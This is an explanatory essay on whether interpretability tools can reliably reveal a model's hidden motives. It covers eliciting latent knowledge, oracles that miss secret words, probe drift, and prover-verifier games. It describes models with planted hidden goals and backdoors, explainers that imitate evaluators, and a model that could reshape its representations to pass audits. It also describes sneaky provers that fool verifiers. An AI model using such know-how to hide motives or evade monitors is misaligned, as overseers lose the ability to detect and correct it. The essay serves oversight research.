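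Explainers are only part of the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusions about risk. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the card underestimates the model's awareness of tests. It also objects that most of the evaluators come from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to the NLA study of test awareness, in which copies of Opus 4.6, trained on summaries by Opus 4.5, wrote and scored the explanations.

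Karvonen and colleagues add that most case studies in system cards don't show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is generally unclear how much the explainer contributed. They want future cards to separate what the explainer revealed from what the transcript already showed. They also note that "the model viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Until explainers get better at predicting the effects of changes, they advise treating such claims as "suggestive evidence" and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations.

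## Can an explainer inherit blind spots or learn to say what is expected?

Auditors most need an explainer for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. But researchers can only train the explainer on questions whose answers they know, and must hope that it stays truthful on the rest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety group Alignment Research Center, explains why it might not.

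### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the plan whose predicted footage people rate highest. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The footage would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the swap somewhere in its computation.

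The researchers therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would answer these cases correctly. One, the direct translator, puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

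| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber carries the diamond out | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A robber swaps in a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data can include the first two rows, but it can't include the third with the right label, because the people labeling it would get it wrong. If the third is included with the wrong label, training favors the human simulator. With one such mistake among 1,000 examples, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels, one more than the translator.

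The explainers that auditors use have a similar problem. An activation oracle can do well in training just by reconstructing the input text from the activations (text inversion). The problem goes further for NLAs, because their warm start uses Claude's guesses about a model's thoughts, which are an observer's opinion.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested remedies on paper, with one side proposing a training method and the other describing a possible situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. The situation doesn't have to be likely, so a counterexample shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail on a real network.

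Some remedies improve the labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This penalizes a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter would still pass if it imitated a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people that physics, but training a network to predict something may take far less computation than finding an explanation people can follow. People could also adopt the AI's model of the world, but that model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond".

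Other remedies leave the labels alone and add a penalty that should fall more heavily on the human simulator.

| What the penalty targets | Why the simulator should suffer | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a full model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a definition of each concept | Definitions get longer as the predictor grows, but human reasoning doesn't |
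| Computing time | It has to reason from the footage, while a translator can look up the answer | In a huge predictor, looking up the answer may take longer |
| Use of the predictor's last steps | It needs the finished footage, which the predictor computes last | A robber disables the camera first and steals only if nobody can notice, so what people will believe is settled before the theft |
| Inconsistent answers | It reports a theft only when people could see it, even if two cases are nearly identical | A reporter may learn to satisfy every consistency check that people can apply |

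Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about computing time and consistency than about the other two, and they described their argument against consistency checks as far from conclusive. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals, which its *ELK prize results* groups by the counterexamples that defeat them. In one popular proposal, which closely resembles an NLA, a second network tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter earns a reward when the guess is good. The objection was that a reporter could encode information about the activations in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions on which people have no firm view. Dingeto's experiments with NLAs later produced false wording of this kind.

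*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) revives another family of proposals. It trains a language model on judgments from several levels of oversight and tells the model which level applies. When the model is used, the method asks it for the judgment an ideal evaluator would give. The Alignment Research Center had objected to similar proposals because the model may simply learn how the evaluators at each level behave. It could then behave badly at a level no real evaluator had reached.

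### A proof that correct feedback isn't enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. Their theorem concerns training methods that depend only on a system's behavior and favor no system over another if both perform perfectly in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce a system that imitates the evaluator.

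The proof depends on two goals that call for the same behavior throughout training. Suppose an engineer correctly labels 10,000 short programs as working or broken. "Say whether the program works" and "say what the engineer would conclude" then produce the same answers on all of them. The goals differ only on programs whose faults the engineer would miss, and the training data contains none. A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If a system can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then any system that gets a perfect score imitates the evaluator, because an honest system would lose points when the evaluator is wrong.

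The first theorem shows that imitation can happen, but not how often. Real training methods are more likely to produce some networks than others, even when all are equally accurate, and this bias might favor honest ones. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that reward or penalize a network for its internal computation. That exception helps little with an activation oracle, because although the oracle reads the target's internals, its own training scores only its answers. The same ambiguity therefore applies to the oracle.

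### Building the explainer from the target

Activation oracles and NLAs usually start as copies of the target. A copy already represents concepts with the same activation directions as the target, so it has less to learn. A language model also generally explains its own computations better than a different model can, even a much more capable one. But if the target has learned to overlook or withhold something, the copy may do the same.

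An explainer that starts from such a copy can still reveal the planted motive. Anthropic built one of its NLAs from the Claude Haiku 3.5 model with that motive. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's explanations mentioned the motive more often as training went on, apart from an unexplained spike around the midpoint. Some explanations named the invented Oxford study, even for generic prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?"

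Auditors could also build the explainer from an earlier version of the target. Anthropic typically starts its NLAs from early snapshots of a Claude model, and the NLAs seem to work well on other versions of the same model, though the researchers haven't studied this carefully. An early snapshot can't have learned a secret from later training, but it may also have no good way to express what that training added.

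### Oracles that stopped naming a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether training an oracle on a secretive model's activations makes the oracle better at reading that model. They taught copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. "Cooperative" copies gave hints without saying the word, and "strict" copies refused to discuss it. They then trained each oracle on activations from a single copy. The table gives results for cooperative copies trained only on the word game.

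| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Oracles trained on the model they were examining did worst. Training on any secretive model lowered the score somewhat, and the rest of the loss was specific to the hidden word. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. With strict models, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

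The original model's oracle could name the hidden word, so the word was still in the activations. It also seems to have reached the failing oracles' own activations, since a linear probe on an oracle's late layers identified it far more often than chance. Such probes may partly detect which model the activations came from, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for their probes on the secretive models. Their case is stronger because the probability of the right word rose again when they removed what the oracle had learned in layers 18 to 23. The failing oracles were often confident in a wrong word, so an auditor couldn't have spotted the problem by looking for uncertain answers.

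The oracles more likely learned to ignore traces of the word than inherited a habit of secrecy, since every oracle was an add-on to the same Qwen3-8B and only the source of the activations differed. A trace of the word may have run through all the activations an oracle trained on, while the correct answers almost never depended on it. Training would then teach the oracle to ignore the trace. If that is right, an audit is most likely to miss a motive that is always present, which is the kind an auditor would most like to find.

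An NLA could have a related blind spot for a motive that adds the same vector to every activation. That vector is part of the average activation, which the reconstructor can learn to supply whatever the explanation says, so training wouldn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning the motive. Nobody has tested this directly, and the NLA that named the planted motive shows that the omission isn't inevitable.

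Bersia and Gaintseva studied five artificial secrets in one small model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. As an easy precaution based on their result, an auditor can still compare an oracle trained on the suspect model with one trained on an earlier version. If only the earlier version's oracle repeatedly names something, the auditor has a lead to investigate.

### Information that may not fit into words

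An activation may contain information that no version of the model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The model may respond to the trigger reliably and still be unable to name it, although methods that analyze the network's components can detect it. They call the concern speculative and say it hasn't appeared to be a barrier in their audits so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because an audit that missed something for this reason would look the same as an audit with nothing to find.

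The reconstruction score doesn't show whether a detail is missing because it is impossible to express or because the verbalizer had no room for it.

Ontology mismatch is a different obstacle, in which the network's concepts have no human equivalent. For example, an AI's model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". Even an explainer that reports as accurately as it can would then have to approximate. Linear probes can detect a concept that has no name, but someone still has to collect labeled examples of it.

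### When the target keeps training

Companies keep training a model after they have built tools to read it. Dingeto tested six pairs of linear probe and model, and in all six, probes that had worked performed near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

The model still encoded the information, but in a different way. Suppose a model marks a fact by setting an activation to (1, 0), and a probe reads the first number. After more training, the model marks the same fact with (0, 1). The probe now reads 0 and reports that the fact is absent.

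Dingeto repaired the probes by running the same texts through the old and new versions and fitting a formula that converts new activations into old ones:

old activation ≈ *A* × new activation + *b*

Here *A* is a table of numbers and *b* is a fixed vector. The repair needs no labels showing which facts the texts contain. It restored the probes in all nine cases. When *A* could only rotate the activations, the repair recovered about half of the loss. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing them along about 16 to 64 directions. Dingeto cites concurrent work by Duan that found the same drift and repair in models with two billion and seven billion weights.

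A monitoring team that keeps an old copy of the model can therefore recalibrate its probes after each round of training. But this translates new activations into the old model's terms, and a concept that only the new model has may have no equivalent there. Auditors looking for what the latest training introduced would still need a new explainer.

### Rewarding the target for a clean explanation

If an explainer reports bad motives, a company might be tempted to train the model until the reports stop. The personal blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the concern that rewarding a model for benign-looking explanations would teach it to satisfy the reader and make NLAs less useful for audits. The model could earn the same reward by losing the motive or by coming to represent it in a form that the explainer describes as harmless. A model that can anticipate the audit might even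 change how it represents the motive deliberately.

Suppose 10 percent of models have a certain fault, and an explainer flags 80 percent of faulty models and 5 percent of sound ones. A clean report then lowers the probability of a fault from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent. If the models are then trained until they all get clean reports, the reports no longer distinguish faulty models from sound ones. The training may have removed some of the faults, but the auditor would have to find out how many by other means.

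*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* says the hope behind this concern is to use interpretability as a test set, so developers should keep such tools for audits and never train on them. The post argues that research on training with them is still reasonable. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection to applying such training straightforwardly to language models, but points to the human brain as a working example of the principle. People feel good when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward must respond to something inside its own learned model of the world.

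Some evidence suggests that the damage can be repaired. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that after a model had trained against probes for toxic text, newly trained probes often detected such text about as well as before, so the information had evidently survived. But fitting new probes requires labeled examples, which are easy to collect for toxic text but unavailable for a motive nobody has confirmed. For such motives, it is safer to keep at least one explainer out of the model's training, preferably one with a different design, since two similar explainers may be misled in the same way.

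### Training against a checker

Training against a checker favors honest explanations under some conditions, which Anil and colleagues (2021) studied in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. In these games, a powerful network, the prover, generates arguments for a particular answer, whether or not it is right. A weaker network, the verifier, is rewarded for reaching the correct answer.

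Suppose a verifier must decide whether a large image contains a small plus sign, but can examine only one spot at a time. A prover always argues that the plus sign is there, and may point to one spot. If there is a plus sign, the prover does best by pointing to it. If there isn't, the verifier won't find one at the chosen spot, so it learns to rely only on what it can confirm. Anil and colleagues proved that this outcome is the stable result in some versions of the game but not others, depending partly on who moves first. In their experiments, the verifier's rule held up even when they froze the verifier and searched directly for messages that would convince it. Merlin-Arthur classifiers apply a similar idea to selected inputs.

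*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) applies the game to language models. Legibility here means how easily someone can check a piece of reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the researchers found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its written solutions harder to check. In their game, they rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They trained the verifier on solutions from both provers and repeated the cycle.

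Over these rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. Although no people took part in the training, people with little time to check the solutions became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The training made honest solutions clearer but also made false ones more convincing, so a reader who doesn't know which prover wrote a solution can't take its clarity as a sign that it's correct.

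The games favor honesty only if checking a claim is easier than inventing a convincing false one, and if the sneaky prover is good enough to expose the verifier's weaknesses. The verifier must also learn from correct answers that come from a source other than the prover, such as an answer key in mathematics. For an NLA, the passage itself could be used to check claims about names and quotations, but there is no answer key for the claim that a model suspects it is being tested. A verifier trained on claims about names and quotations could learn to reward whatever a well-informed reader of the passage would find believable, and then judge claims about the model's suspicions by the same standard.
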